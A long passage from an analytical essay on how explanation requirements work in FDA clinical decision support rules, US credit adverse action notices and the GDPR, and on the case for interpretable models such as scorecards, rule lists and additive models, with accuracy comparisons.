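In 2026 the FDA moved the test to the fourth criterion, where it fits the statute better. If software is supposed to let a doctor review the basis of a recommendation, it is reasonable to ask whether she will have time. But the change does not fully answer Thompson. Congress listed the opportunity to review as a factor in the FDA's power to resume regulating dangerous software. To use that power, the FDA must publish a finding and allow a period for comment. A critic could argue that the FDA should deal with urgency through that procedure.

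The move made little practical difference, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), which also notes that the FDA still hasn't defined "time-critical". The examples give some idea of what it means. A tool that predicts a cardiovascular event within the next 24 hours is a device, but the FDA will leave alone one that estimates the risk of death 90 days or a year after a lung transplant. Many decisions fall between these time frames. Innolitics' *2026 Clinical Decision Support and General Wellness Guidance Updates* (2026) advises developers to assume that the FDA will regulate anything meant to trigger action within minutes to hours.

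The FDA changed its policy more substantially on single recommendations. In 2022 it linked them to automation bias, people's tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestion. NAMSA's *FDA Releases Long-Awaited Final Guidance for Clinical Decision Support Software* summarises the worry that a doctor may accept a single answer too readily, whereas a list gives her options to weigh. The FDA now says it does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets all the other conditions. Its examples include a tool that recommends a specific antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and previous antibiotics.

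A good argument for this change is that when only one treatment is right, a developer who must supply a list has to add worse ones. But the developer now judges whether only one option is appropriate, and a doctor who sees a single answer has no alternatives in front of her that might make her doubt it. The software also legally remains a device, so the FDA could resume enforcing the rules without using the procedure for reclaiming excluded software.

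Automation bias moved to the fourth criterion, along with urgency. The FDA distinguishes errors of commission, where a doctor follows wrong advice, from errors of omission, where she fails to act because the software did not prompt her. It says it will consider how automated a tool is when deciding whether professionals can independently review the tool's advice. Only experiments can show how often clinicians catch wrong advice, and the FDA does not ask developers for any in the guidance. It says only that developers may in some cases need to test whether users can understand the information they receive.

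### A reference book or a transfer of the regulator's work

A doctor who is unsure about a treatment can look it up in a textbook, which the FDA has never had to approve. She decides whether the advice applies to her patient and takes responsibility for the result. Supporters of the exclusion see a checkable tool as a faster way of doing this. The kidney tool finds the right part of the guideline and shows how the patient fits it, so they think reviewing the software before sale would add cost and delay while giving the specialist little she could not find out herself.

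Innolitics makes the argument in economic terms. Without the FDA, every hospital and doctor would have to run their own validation study before trusting a product that nobody could explain in plain clinical language. The agency spares them this work by evaluating the product once. If users can easily interpret a product and the risk is low, FDA review saves them less work, and the agency can use its reviewers' time elsewhere.

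FDA review is also less thorough than people may assume. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism*, an article on the language of medical AI, cites a review of 903 AI-enabled devices that the FDA had authorised up to August 2024. In that review, 24 percent of the devices had no clinical performance study, and only 2 percent of the studies were randomised trials. Excluding a tool from FDA review may therefore lose less evidence than it seems. But the article also reports that devices without clinical validation were 2.8 times more likely to be recalled, which supports asking for more evidence from regulated devices rather than less from excluded ones.

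Critics object that the exclusion passes the regulator's work to doctors, and that nobody checks whether they can do it. The economic argument can support them too. If thousands of doctors must each judge whether ten clinical sites resemble their own, they repeat the same work with less time, less data and usually less statistical training than an FDA reviewer. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that provider groups made a related point in October 2026. They urged the FDA to hold technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI devices because, they said, the makers are best equipped to evaluate their tools. The groups were discussing products that the FDA regulates, and their argument is stronger for software that it does not review.

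The EU relies much less on doctors' checks than the US does. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* explains that software which informs diagnostic or treatment decisions is by default a Class IIa medical device, and belongs in a higher class if a wrong decision could cause serious deterioration or death. The article also identifies a weakness in both systems, which classify software by its intended purpose even though its influence on doctors depends on how they behave. A tool that its developer sincerely intends to inform doctors can in practice make their decisions for them.

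The comparison with a reference book suits some excluded tools but not others. A specialist can check a guideline-based recommendation because the guideline contains the standard for judging it. She can't check an estimated 12 percent risk of death in the same way, because neither her patient's survival nor death would show that the estimate was wrong. Only the outcomes of many similar patients could show that, and she may not see enough of them in her career. The FDA nevertheless applies the exclusion to some risk estimates, including its lung transplant example. For those tools, the doctor depends on the developer's validation study, much as an FDA reviewer would, but she can't demand a better one.

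### Language models that cite their sources

The fourth criterion is hardest to apply to large language models, because they can give a doctor a page of reasons and references for almost any recommendation. OpenEvidence, a tool for clinicians, answers questions in ordinary language with references to medical research. According to Martyniuk and McNeil's *OpenEvidence* (2026), the tool's chief executive, Daniel Nadler, calls it a search engine that always provides sources and rejects the term "answer engine". That description makes it sound more like a reference book.

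Lawyers and consultants disagree about whether generative AI tools can qualify for the exclusion. Orrick's *FDA Eases Oversight for AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support Software and Wearables* (2026) reads the guidance as covering certain generative AI features if clinicians can understand and verify the logic and inputs. Innolitics considers the question open. *From "assistant" to "autonomous"*, an article on legal liability, argues that generative models fail the fourth criterion because no doctor can inspect the real basis of an answer, which is a series of probabilities for the next piece of text. Asking the model for an explanation only produces more output from the same model.

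The disagreement is partly about whether "basis" means whatever caused the model to produce a recommendation or the evidence that justifies it. Today's language models cannot qualify under the first reading, but they might under the second. A doctor can check a colleague's suggestion against the literature without knowing what made the colleague think of it, and she could check a model's suggestion the same way. The FDA's examples support both readings. The mammography tool fails to qualify partly because the doctor doesn't know what influenced its output, while the chemotherapy tool qualifies largely because she can read the studies.

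The evidential reading seems more useful to patients, since a doctor mainly needs to know whether a treatment is justified. But its usefulness depends on the quality of the references. *When fluency outpaces provenance* separates three questions about a citation: whether the source exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it is adequate for the user's situation. It cites the SourceCheckup evaluation, in which sources with working links did not always support the answers, even when the model had retrieved documents before answering.

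Invented references are easier to catch than real ones that do not support the claim. A doctor who clicks a link and finds nothing knows that something is wrong, but if the link opens a respectable paper on the right disease, she has to read it to discover that it does not support the recommendation. In one test with GPT-5, researchers could fully verify about 62 percent of the citations to journal articles and 36 percent of those to books, according to *Multidimensional evaluation of large language models on the AAP in-service examination*. OpenAI has since replaced GPT-5, and newer models may do better.

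Interviews suggest that some doctors check less thoroughly than that. In *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Primary Care*, doctors in the United States and the Netherlands said they checked answers by relying on their own knowledge and gut feeling, rereading the text, or asking the model further questions. Some also looked at which sources the model had used and whether they were reliable, and this reassured them. But a reputable source may not support the model's claim, and asking the model more questions is not an independent check because the doctor is still relying on the model.

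Checking can also take too long, even when the decision is not urgent. Suppose a doctor asks which antibiotic would suit a pregnant patient with weak kidneys, and the tool gives a six-sentence answer with eight references. At five minutes per reference, checking takes 40 minutes, and she might have found the answer faster herself. She would also see only the studies the model cited. If it left out a trial that found harm, she would be misled even if all eight references were genuine and supported the answer. The FDA wants recommendations to rest on inputs that do not omit material information, but a doctor cannot confirm this from a list of references.

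In *Promise or Precaution*, eleven clinicians in six countries searched OpenEvidence for ten common conditions and produced 80 evaluations. They rated about 88 percent of the searches as completely or almost entirely accurate, and gave a lower score of 75 percent for argument and evidence. The study was small and exploratory, and it used its authors' ratings rather than patients' outcomes. Even so, a doctor could reasonably trust a tool with a strong record. She would then be relying on the tool's performance instead of reviewing each answer. To meet the fourth criterion, developers must not intend doctors to rely on a tool in this way.

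Software might do some of the checking. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* describes a method that breaks an answer into claims and checks each against source documents. This could make a doctor's review much quicker, but the doctor would then depend on the checking program, and someone would have to test how many unsupported claims it missed.

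A language model may also give advice that the exclusion doesn't cover. Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2024), in *Large language model non-compliance with FDA guidance for clinical decision support devices*, told GPT-4 and Llama 3 to support professionals' judgement without issuing specific directives, especially in emergencies. They asked for advice in five medical settings and repeated each set of requests five times. All the final answers about preventive care followed the instructions. When the researchers described emergencies such as sepsis or a stroke, GPT-4 gave device-like advice every time and Llama 3 did so in 52 percent of responses. The experiment showed that an instruction based on the FDA's criteria did not keep these models, both from May 2024, within those criteria. It did not show that the models were dangerous, since all the advice was clinically appropriate. The developer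 of a tool that accepts any question needs a more reliable way to stop it from answering urgent ones.

At least one tool of this type, Prof Valmed, has gone through a formal assessment in Europe. According to *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism*, it uses a language model to search a curated database of guidelines and medical literature, and in 2025 it became the first such tool approved as a Class IIb device. In the United States, the FDA (2026) asked for comments in August on how to regulate generative AI devices. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) replied that the word "device" should not cover software functions outside the legal definition. If the FDA agrees, the maker of a language model that cites its sources will still be the first to judge whether a doctor can check the answers.

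## Credit decisions and the duty to give reasons

The developer of a clinical tool can avoid FDA review by giving doctors enough information to check the tool's advice. Since the 1970s, American lenders have had to give reasons to the applicants they reject, but doing so does not reduce their other regulatory duties. Credit is therefore a good place to see what giving reasons can achieve, and how much an interpretable model helps lenders to give them.

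### What US lenders must tell applicants

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 forbids lenders to discriminate on grounds that now include race, sex, religion, age and marital status. Regulation B, which has been the responsibility of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) since 2011, implements the Act. Under section 1002.9, a lender that refuses credit or worsens its terms must give the customer an adverse action notice. The notice must state the specific principal reasons or tell her that she has a right to ask for them. The lender can't just say that she fell short of its internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score.

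The CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires a lender's stated reasons to "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The lender may not leave out a principal reason, though the CFPB thinks a list of more than four is unlikely to help anyone. If the age of a car led to the refusal, the lender must say so, even if the applicant can't see how it relates to repaying a loan. But the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it can write "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short.

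Under a separate law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a lender that relies on a credit report and uses a credit score must disclose the score and up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if one is the number of recent inquiries about the applicant. Listing these factors doesn't satisfy the duty to give the principal reasons for the lender's decision, because the factors explain only the score. For example, high card balances may have lowered an applicant's score, but the lender may have refused her because her income was too low for the loan.

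According to the CFPB (2014), the duty to give principal reasons under the Act and Regulation B applies to all methods of evaluating credit, whether a person uses judgement or a scoring system. A loan officer who decides by judgement must take the reasons from the parts of the file she reviewed. If a lender scores applicants and then has an officer assess those who pass, the reasons must come from the stage at which the applicant failed.

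A short points card makes this duty easier to meet but does not remove it. A clerk can compare the applicant's points item by item, without the attribution methods that other lenders use to divide a complex model's output among its inputs. Regulation B gives lenders more freedom to consider age in some scoring systems, but a system qualifies through statistical validation rather than readability.

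The notices are also meant to expose errors. In Circular 2023-03, the CFPB (2024) wrote that they help prevent and identify discrimination and let people improve their credit or correct a lender's mistakes. This matters for the version of the safety argument in which applicants review the decisions. A woman who reads "delinquent credit obligations" and has never missed a payment knows her records are wrong, and she may be the only person who could notice. She is much less likely to catch a badly chosen weight, because the notice doesn't show the weights and she sees only one of the lender's decisions.

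### One scorecard, two reasons

A lender that can read its whole model still has to decide which factors were the principal reasons for a denial. The commentary suggests two ways to do this for a credit score. The lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for applicants who scored at or just above the pass mark, or with the average for all applicants. The principal reasons are the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the chosen average.

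Suppose a scorecard has only two factors, credit use and length of credit history, and more points are better on both. An applicant gets 40 points for credit use and 25 for history.

| Factor | Applicant | Average near the pass mark | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit use | 40 | 50 | 10 | 75 | 35 |
| Length of history | 25 | 45 | 20 | 50 | 25 |

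Compared with people who barely passed, the applicant is 20 points short on history and 10 on credit use, so history is the main reason. The main reason becomes credit use when she is compared with all applicants, because she is then 35 points short on credit use and 25 on history. The scorecard, her points and the decision are the same in both calculations. The answers differ because people near the pass mark also tend to score rather poorly on credit use, so her score stands out less among them.

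With two factors, the lender can list both. If the scorecard had twenty factors and the lender listed four, the choice of comparison group could determine which four the applicant was told about. The CFPB accepts either method, and any other that gives substantially similar results to one of them. A lender that expected complaints about a particular factor could choose the method that ranked it lower. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, add that it is unclear whether lenders use either method.

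The applicant can't learn from either calculation what to do next. Suppose the pass mark is 90 and she has 65 points, so she needs 25 more. If she can pay down her cards, she could raise her credit use points from 40 to 65, perhaps within months. A longer credit history could also earn her the 25 points, but that might take years. A notice that named only her credit history would be true but would leave out her best chance of getting the loan.

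The scorecard meets premise 2 of the safety argument because anyone can see the real basis of its outputs. But what counts as the reason for a refusal also depends on whom the lender compares the applicant with, which the scorecard does not specify.

### Objections to naming a few factors

The advice about paying down her cards is a counterfactual explanation, which describes a change in someone's data that would have changed the result. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed such explanations for automated decisions in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017). Their ideal explanation changes the data as little as possible. A lender might tell an applicant that it would have approved her if she had earned $5,000 more.

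Barocas and colleagues distinguish the two kinds of explanation by purpose. Principal reasons show the applicant what counted most heavily against her, which she arguably deserves to know even if she can't change it. A counterfactual explanation helps her get a different result. Both include only a few of the model's inputs, which Barocas and colleagues argue makes them less useful and more subjective than they look.

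One problem is that people can't change one input without changing others. An applicant told that she needs a higher income could take a better-paid job, but that would reset her length of employment, which the lender may also score. She could follow the advice exactly and be refused again. If she waited for a raise in her current job, her length of employment would grow, so she might need less extra income than the lender had said. The lender could warn her not to change jobs, but only if it foresaw that she might.

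Which change counts as "smallest" also depends on how the lender compares different kinds of change. Barocas and colleagues imagine one lender whose data make a year of employment equivalent to $5,000 of income, and a competitor whose data make it equivalent to $10,000. The two lenders could give the same applicant different advice, and neither figure reflects how hard it would be for her to earn more. An applicant with a sick parent may be unable to work extra hours that would be easy for someone else.

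Advice can also go out of date, because lenders regularly retrain their models. In some models, a change helps only up to a point. A model might score people with two to four years in their job above those with five or more, so an applicant who waited too long would do worse. Lenders also set interest rates, so an applicant who learns how to qualify for an expensive loan may not learn how to qualify for a cheap one, and the lender has a financial interest in which one it describes.

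Counterfactual explanations also pose a risk to anti-discrimination law. They favour factors that people can change, so they may omit a fixed characteristic that largely decided the outcome. The applicant would then believe that she could have changed the outcome. Principal reasons are better here because the lender has to report what counted most, even if the applicant can't change it.

Several of these objections have replies. Wachter and colleagues suggested giving people several counterfactuals, so that applicants could choose the one that suited them. Some companies offer interactive tools for testing changes, such as Credit Karma's score simulator. Wachter and colleagues also argued that the law should treat a counterfactual as a promise, so that an applicant who made the changes would get the loan even if the lender had since retrained its model. However, the lender would then have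 to lend to some people whom its newer model classified as bad risks.

Barocas and colleagues accept that several counterfactuals or an interactive tool might help, but point out that people could reconstruct the model from enough of these answers. Lenders who want to keep their models secret or prevent gaming are therefore unlikely to offer them. A lender willing to publish a readable scorecard would not have the secrecy problem. Applicants could work out their own options, and anyone could see whether more years in a job ever lowered the score. Applicants still wouldn't know how a new job would affect the rest of their lives, or whether the scorecard would be the same next year.

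These objections apply more to adverse action notices as advice than as a way to catch mistakes in someone's records. If a lender lists a bankruptcy that an applicant never had, she can spot the error even without knowing the easiest way to get approved. Barocas and colleagues want the law to make lenders disclose how they select the reasons, which would at least reveal the comparison group in the scorecard example. They also suggest a legal duty to give explanations that serve the applicant's interests, and research into what people do after receiving an explanation.

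### The circulars on complex algorithms

A lender that uses a complex model may be unable to identify the principal reasons for a credit decision. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the CFPB concluded that such a lender must still provide them, even if it does not understand its own technology.

The CFPB's Circular 2023-03, released in September 2023, dealt with lenders that gave imprecise reasons. Regulation B's sample forms list common reasons, and some lenders might tick the closest one. In the CFPB's example, an algorithm refuses someone because of her profession and the lender ticks "income insufficient for amount of credit requested". That would probably break the law, even if the lender believed that profession mattered because it predicted income. A lender that cut a customer's credit limit because of where she shopped would probably have to say more than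 "purchasing history". It might need to name the type of shop or the goods she bought.

Neither circular is still in force. *CFPB Guidance Tracker Rescinded & Remaining*, which the law firm Morgan Lewis updated in April 2026, lists both as withdrawn on 12 May 2025, when the CFPB revoked nearly 70 guidance documents.

The withdrawal did not repeal the duty, because the circulars only explained how the CFPB read existing law. Section 1002.9 and its commentary still require the actual reasons. Under an appendix to Regulation B, ticking the closest reason on the form is still not enough if the lender did not use that factor. A lender that cannot tell why its model refused someone therefore cannot send a lawful notice. The commentary requires the factor that the lender actually scored, so the argument that "income insufficient" is an acceptable description of a score based on profession looks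 weak, although the loss of the CFPB's worked examples leaves room to make it.

Enforcement may matter more to lenders than the missing examples. Morgan Lewis reports that the CFPB has dismissed most of its enforcement actions since February 2025. State attorneys general and other regulators can enforce some of the same laws, but lenders who expect few penalties for vague or inaccurate reasons have less to gain from a model that makes accurate reasons easy to find.

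### The end of the effects test

Regulation B also used to contain an effects test, which the Federal Reserve Board included in 1977. Under this test, a lender could break the law without intending to discriminate if a neutral-looking practice had a disproportionately negative effect on a protected group, which lawyers call disparate-impact liability. The lender had a defence if the practice met a legitimate business need and no practice with a less unequal effect could reasonably meet that need as well.

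The CFPB removed the effects test in a rule it published on 22 April 2026, which took effect on 21 July. Regulation B now states that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not provide for such a test. Neutral criteria break the law only if a lender designs or applies them as proxies, intending to favour or disadvantage people because of a protected characteristic. According to the National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, the rule left adverse action notices unchanged (*CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, 2026).

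The loss of the test matters because the reasons given to individual applicants don't reveal gaps in approval rates between groups. Suppose a lender approves 70 percent of applicants born in the United States and 50 percent of those born abroad, largely because recent immigrants have short credit histories. Each rejected applicant receives a notice that accurately cites length of credit history. An applicant can't see the gap from her own notice, and a reviewer with every refusal notice would still need to know who had been approved. Under the old test, a court could also have asked whether another factor, such as rent payments, predicted repayment as well with a smaller gap. It would have needed repayment records as well as approval rates to answer that.

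The new rule applies equally to a points-based scorecard and a neural network, so it gives interpretable models no relief. Bank supervisors still expect banks to test their models' accuracy, but an accurate model can still exclude people whom an equally accurate alternative would accept.

The CFPB justified the change by concluding that the best reading of the Act does not authorise disparate-impact claims, and that it therefore did not need to consider the Act's purpose. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026) reports that the CFPB received about 64,500 comments on the proposal, most of them opposed, and adopted it as proposed.

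The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organisations sued in a federal court in Washington on 27 May. National Fair Housing Alliance's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) lists the others as Rise Economy, a non-profit that works to expand access to credit, and BLDS and SolasAI, two companies that help lenders test for discrimination. The companies have a commercial interest in the outcome, and the complaint states that they have lost work because of the rule. The plaintiffs argue that disparate-impact liability is especially important now that automated models decide who gets credit and at what price, because modellers can "bake in" past discrimination through the data they use.

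Much of the legal dispute is over whether the Act's ban on discrimination "on the basis of" protected characteristics covers disparate impact. The plaintiffs point out that the Supreme Court used the same phrase in *Griggs v. Duke Power* in 1971, when it held that neutral employment practices could be unlawful because of their effects. They add that Congress rejected bills in 1995 and 1997 that would have limited the Act to intentional discrimination. But the Court held in 2015 that a discrimination law covers disparate impact if its text refers to the consequences of actions as well as to people's state of mind, and "on the basis of" does not obviously refer to consequences. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) argues that the Act lacks the usual language for disparate-impact claims and that the Supreme Court may well agree with the CFPB.

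The plaintiffs did not ask the court to suspend the rule while it considers the case. Both sides will file arguments until 12 January 2027, and Consumer Finance Monitor expects the loser to appeal. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that the National Urban League and the Massachusetts Association of Community Development Corporations brought a second case in Massachusetts on 29 October. The two groups argue that credit discrimination persists and that the rule will create new obstacles for the families and small businesses they serve. Both lawsuits also challenge changes to the rules on discouraging applicants and on special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups.

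Some tests based on effects remain outside Regulation B. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) warns lenders that they may still face disparate-impact claims under state laws and the Fair Housing Act. The Act covers mortgages and other loans secured on a home, so a customer seeking a credit card or car loan may now depend on her state's law.

### What the EU requires in an explanation

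European law places a different duty on those who score people. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives a person access to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain significant, fully automated decisions. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union explained what this means for a credit score.

A mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer, known in the case as CK, a €10-a-month contract based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had not told her enough about how it had produced her score. When she tried to enforce that decision, a court in Vienna asked an expert what information she should receive. The expert's list included her personal data, the mathematical formula, the value given to her for each factor, and the ranges within which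 different data received the same value. To let her check this information, Dun & Bradstreet would also have to provide a list of other scores it had calculated in the six months before and after hers.

The Court of Justice of the European Union held that people have a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company actually applied. It ruled that a company can't meet this duty merely by handing over a complex mathematical formula or describing every step in detail, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. Nor can a company use the complexity of its system as an excuse. CK must be able to understand which of her personal data went into the decision. The court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that she must also be able to understand how the company used them.

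The court suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how far different data would have changed the result. This is a counterfactual explanation, so Barocas and colleagues' objections apply. CK would still learn more from it than from a US notice that said only "length of residence". But US lenders must give reasons to everyone they refuse, or tell them how to get reasons, even if a loan officer made the decision. The EU right covers only automated decisions, and the person has to ask.

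A readable model could also help a company meet this duty. The judgment rules out complex formulas as explanations, but a short points card with CK's own points filled in might be acceptable if the company explained it in plain language. The dispute over whether logistic regression is AI does not affect the duty, because the GDPR applies to automated decisions whatever technique produces them.

The court also held that EU law does not allow a blanket rule like Austria's, which generally denied people access to information if it would reveal a trade secret. A company that claims secrecy must show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see. The regulator or court can therefore compare the company's explanation with the model, but only when there is a dispute.

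Dun & Bradstreet told CK that it gave certain social and demographic data about her equal weight. According to the court in Vienna, the information she received suggested that she was creditworthy, but the assessment the phone company used had found the opposite. The explanation was very simple, but it did not account for the refusal. The Court of Justice held that Dun & Bradstreet must explain how it had reached the result the phone company used.

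## Models built to be readable, and what they cost in accuracy

A company whose whole model fits on one page doesn't have to reconstruct its reasons after refusing a customer. Researchers have built such models for credit, medicine and criminal justice, and Rudin wants the law to favour them in high-stakes decisions. Whether the law should do so depends largely on how much accuracy developers lose by using them.

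### Points, rules and curves

A points score adds and subtracts whole numbers. Rudin's example predicts whether someone leaving prison will be arrested again within three years. The person gets one point for two or more earlier arrests, another for five or more, another for an arrest under a local ordinance, and another for being 18 to 24 at release. Anyone aged 40 or over loses a point. A total of 0 means a risk of 26.9 percent, 1 means 50 percent and 2 means 73.1 percent. A 22-year-old with three earlier arrests, none under a local ordinance, has two points, for a risk of 73.1 percent. A 30-year-old with the same record has a risk of 50 percent.

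An algorithm chose the items and points in the score, though it looks like something a parole officer might have written. The algorithm searched for whole-number points from −10 to 10 that fitted past cases well with few items. Rounding the weights of an ordinary logistic regression is quicker, but Rudin says it tends to give less accurate scores.

A rule list is a chain of if-then statements. Rudin's best-known example predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. The algorithm that produced it, CORELS, looks for the list with the lowest value of

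share of past cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

If λ is 0.01, another rule is worth adding only if it reduces error by at least one percentage point. On records from Broward County, Florida, these three rules used far fewer entries than COMPAS but had similar true and false positive rates.

A generalised additive model gives each input its own curve and adds up the results:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

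Here p is the probability of the outcome, b₀ is a starting value, and each f is a curve that the method learns from past cases. In a logistic regression every curve is a straight line. Rudin (2025) points out in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* that straight lines are often unrealistic. For example, the risk of committing another crime should fall with age and then level off, which a straight line can't show. A points score is an additive model whose curves are steps.

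Suppose a lender uses an additive model with three inputs to predict whether an applicant will fail to repay. The figures are invented.

| Input | Applicant's value | Reading from the curve |
|---|---|---|
| Starting value | | −2.0 |
| Income | $60,000 | −0.4 |
| Share of card limit used | 80 percent | +0.9 |
| Age of oldest account | 2 years | +0.5 |
| Total | | −1.0 |

The total of −1.0 converts to a probability of 1 / (1 + e¹), or about 27 percent. If she used only 30 percent of her limit and the curve's value there were −0.3, the total would be −2.2 and the probability about 10 percent. Anyone with the printed curves could do this calculation.

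*Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) notes that additive models are highly interpretable only if they are simple enough. Nobody could keep 400 curves in mind. These models also miss interactions between inputs, such as debt mattering more when income is low. Developers can add a joint surface for a pair of inputs, which often improves accuracy but gives the reader more to check.

### Asthma and pneumonia

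The best-known case for readable models comes from a project in the 1990s. Researchers trained several models to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. A neural network was the most accurate. Another model consisted of readable rules, one of which was that asthma lowered a patient's risk of death.

Doctors knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, so hospitals had been sending pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the prompt treatment meant that fewer of them died. The neural network was trained on records of these patients and had probably learned to link asthma with a lower risk of death. If a hospital had used it to decide whom to send home, patients with asthma could have died. The researchers chose a logistic regression instead.

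Rich Caruana and colleagues recounted this case in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015). They also trained an additive model on pneumonia records, and asthma again appeared to lower the risk of death. This time a doctor could see the asthma term and correct it, and the model was about as accurate as the opaque ones they tried.

The mistake would have raised the model's score on an ordinary accuracy test, because the test patients had received the same intensive care. This strongly supports the idea that readers can find defects that tests miss. But the readers needed to know already that asthma was dangerous, and the same error in an unfamiliar laboratory value might have looked plausible to them. The researchers found the problem by training a readable model alongside the opaque one. A developer could do the same to check its data and still deploy the opaque model.

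### Rudin's argument

Rudin's case for favouring readable models has three premises and a conclusion.

1. When outcomes are uncertain, many different models predict them about equally well.
2. When there are many such models, at least one of them is usually readable.
3. In a high-stakes use, a readable model is better than an equally accurate opaque one.
4. So anyone who wants to use an opaque model for such a purpose should have to justify it.

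Many different models can predict the same outcome about equally well. The statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after a Japanese film in which witnesses give different accounts of the same murder. The Rashomon set contains the models whose accuracy is close to the best available. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) explains why uncertain outcomes might enlarge this set. Whether someone repays a loan depends partly on events no lender can foresee, such as an illness. A very flexible model learns these accidents along with the real patterns, so it does worse on new applicants. Analysts notice this and switch to simpler types of model, and a larger share of those come close to the best accuracy.

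The argument for premise 2 is geometric. Each model is treated as a point, and the distance between two points is how much their functions differ. If every complex model has a simple one within a distance δ, and the Rashomon set has room for ten separate balls of radius δ, then the set contains at least ten simple models, one in each ball. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) proves results of this kind under stated assumptions.

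The proof has two limits. "Simple" here means that a model belongs to a simpler mathematical class, not that a doctor or loan officer can necessarily follow it. And the conclusion doesn't follow if simple models can't come close enough to the complex ones. As a practical check, *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) recommends training several very different types of model on the data. If they perform similarly, the Rashomon set is probably large.

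For premise 3, Rudin argues that people can find and fix the flaws of a readable model, whereas a post-hoc explanation of an opaque one may be false. When she helped predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1 percent. Models that the engineers could read helped the team correct the data and its own assumptions, which improved the predictions much more than the choice of algorithm did.

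In her statement to the US Senate, Rudin proposes a rule based on this conclusion. It would forbid opaque models in decisions that seriously affect people's lives, unless nobody can build a readable model that is just as accurate. The rule would apply to tabular data, the kind that fits in a spreadsheet, when outcomes are uncertain. She wants it to cover at least bail, parole, home loans and many healthcare decisions. She would allow exceptions for models that are 100 percent accurate and for results that people can easily check.

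Readable models would get relief only in the sense that other models would face an extra requirement. Suppose two lenders each spend six months validating a credit score. The lender with the points card can then start using it, while the lender with the neural network must also look for a readable alternative and show that none is as good.

### How large the gap is

Rudin's favourite evidence comes from a competition that FICO, the credit scoring company, ran with Google and several universities in 2018. Entrants had to use 23 facts about credit history to predict who would default on a loan. The organisers didn't think a readable model could be accurate, so they told entrants to build an opaque one and explain it afterwards. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compared several methods on the same data.

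| Model | AUC |
|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.757 |
| Boosted trees | 0.789 |
| Eight-layer neural network | 0.792 |
| Logistic regression | 0.801 |
| Two-layer additive model (readable) | 0.806 |

The results varied by about 0.02 to 0.03 between test samples, so most of these differences could be due to chance. A decision tree with only seven end points also matched the best opaque models' accuracy of about 72 percent.

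Boosted trees depended most on an outside estimate of the applicant's risk, while logistic regression depended most on how much of her available credit she was using. Two equally accurate models could therefore produce different principal reasons for refusing the same applicant. If both models were readable, each reason would accurately describe how its model reached the decision, but neither would be the only defensible reason.

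Older evidence is similar. In 2001 Bruce Hoadley of Fair Isaac (now FICO) reported that a large scorecard slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 weights. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites the statistician David Hand's finding that simple models often had more than 90 percent of the predictive power of complex ones on a standard collection of datasets.

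More recent benchmarks are less favourable to readable models, mainly because of tabular foundation models. These are large neural networks trained in advance on huge numbers of tables, many of them artificial. A user supplies past cases with known outcomes, and the network predicts new ones without further training. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives results from October 2026 for 99 methods on the 51 datasets of TabArena, a public benchmark.

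| Method | Elo rating | Average gap to the best method |
|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular, a foundation model | 1,957 | 4.4% |
| LightGBM, a form of boosted trees | 1,368 | 17.7% |
| Explainable boosting machine, an additive model | 1,220 | 21.2% |
| Linear model | 949 | 34.6% |

In the Elo system, which comes from chess, the difference between two models' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other, as *Xiaomi-TabLDM* (2026) explains. By this measure, the additive model should lose to LightGBM on about 70 percent of datasets and to Kumo-Tabular on almost 99 percent.

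Ratings don't show how large each win is, so the last column matters more. It shows how much lower the best method's error is than a model's on each dataset, as an average percentage. For yes-or-no predictions, the error is 1 minus the AUC. If the average applied to a readable model with an AUC of 0.80, the best rival would reach about 0.84. That overstates the gain a developer could expect, because the comparison picks the best method for each dataset after the results are known.

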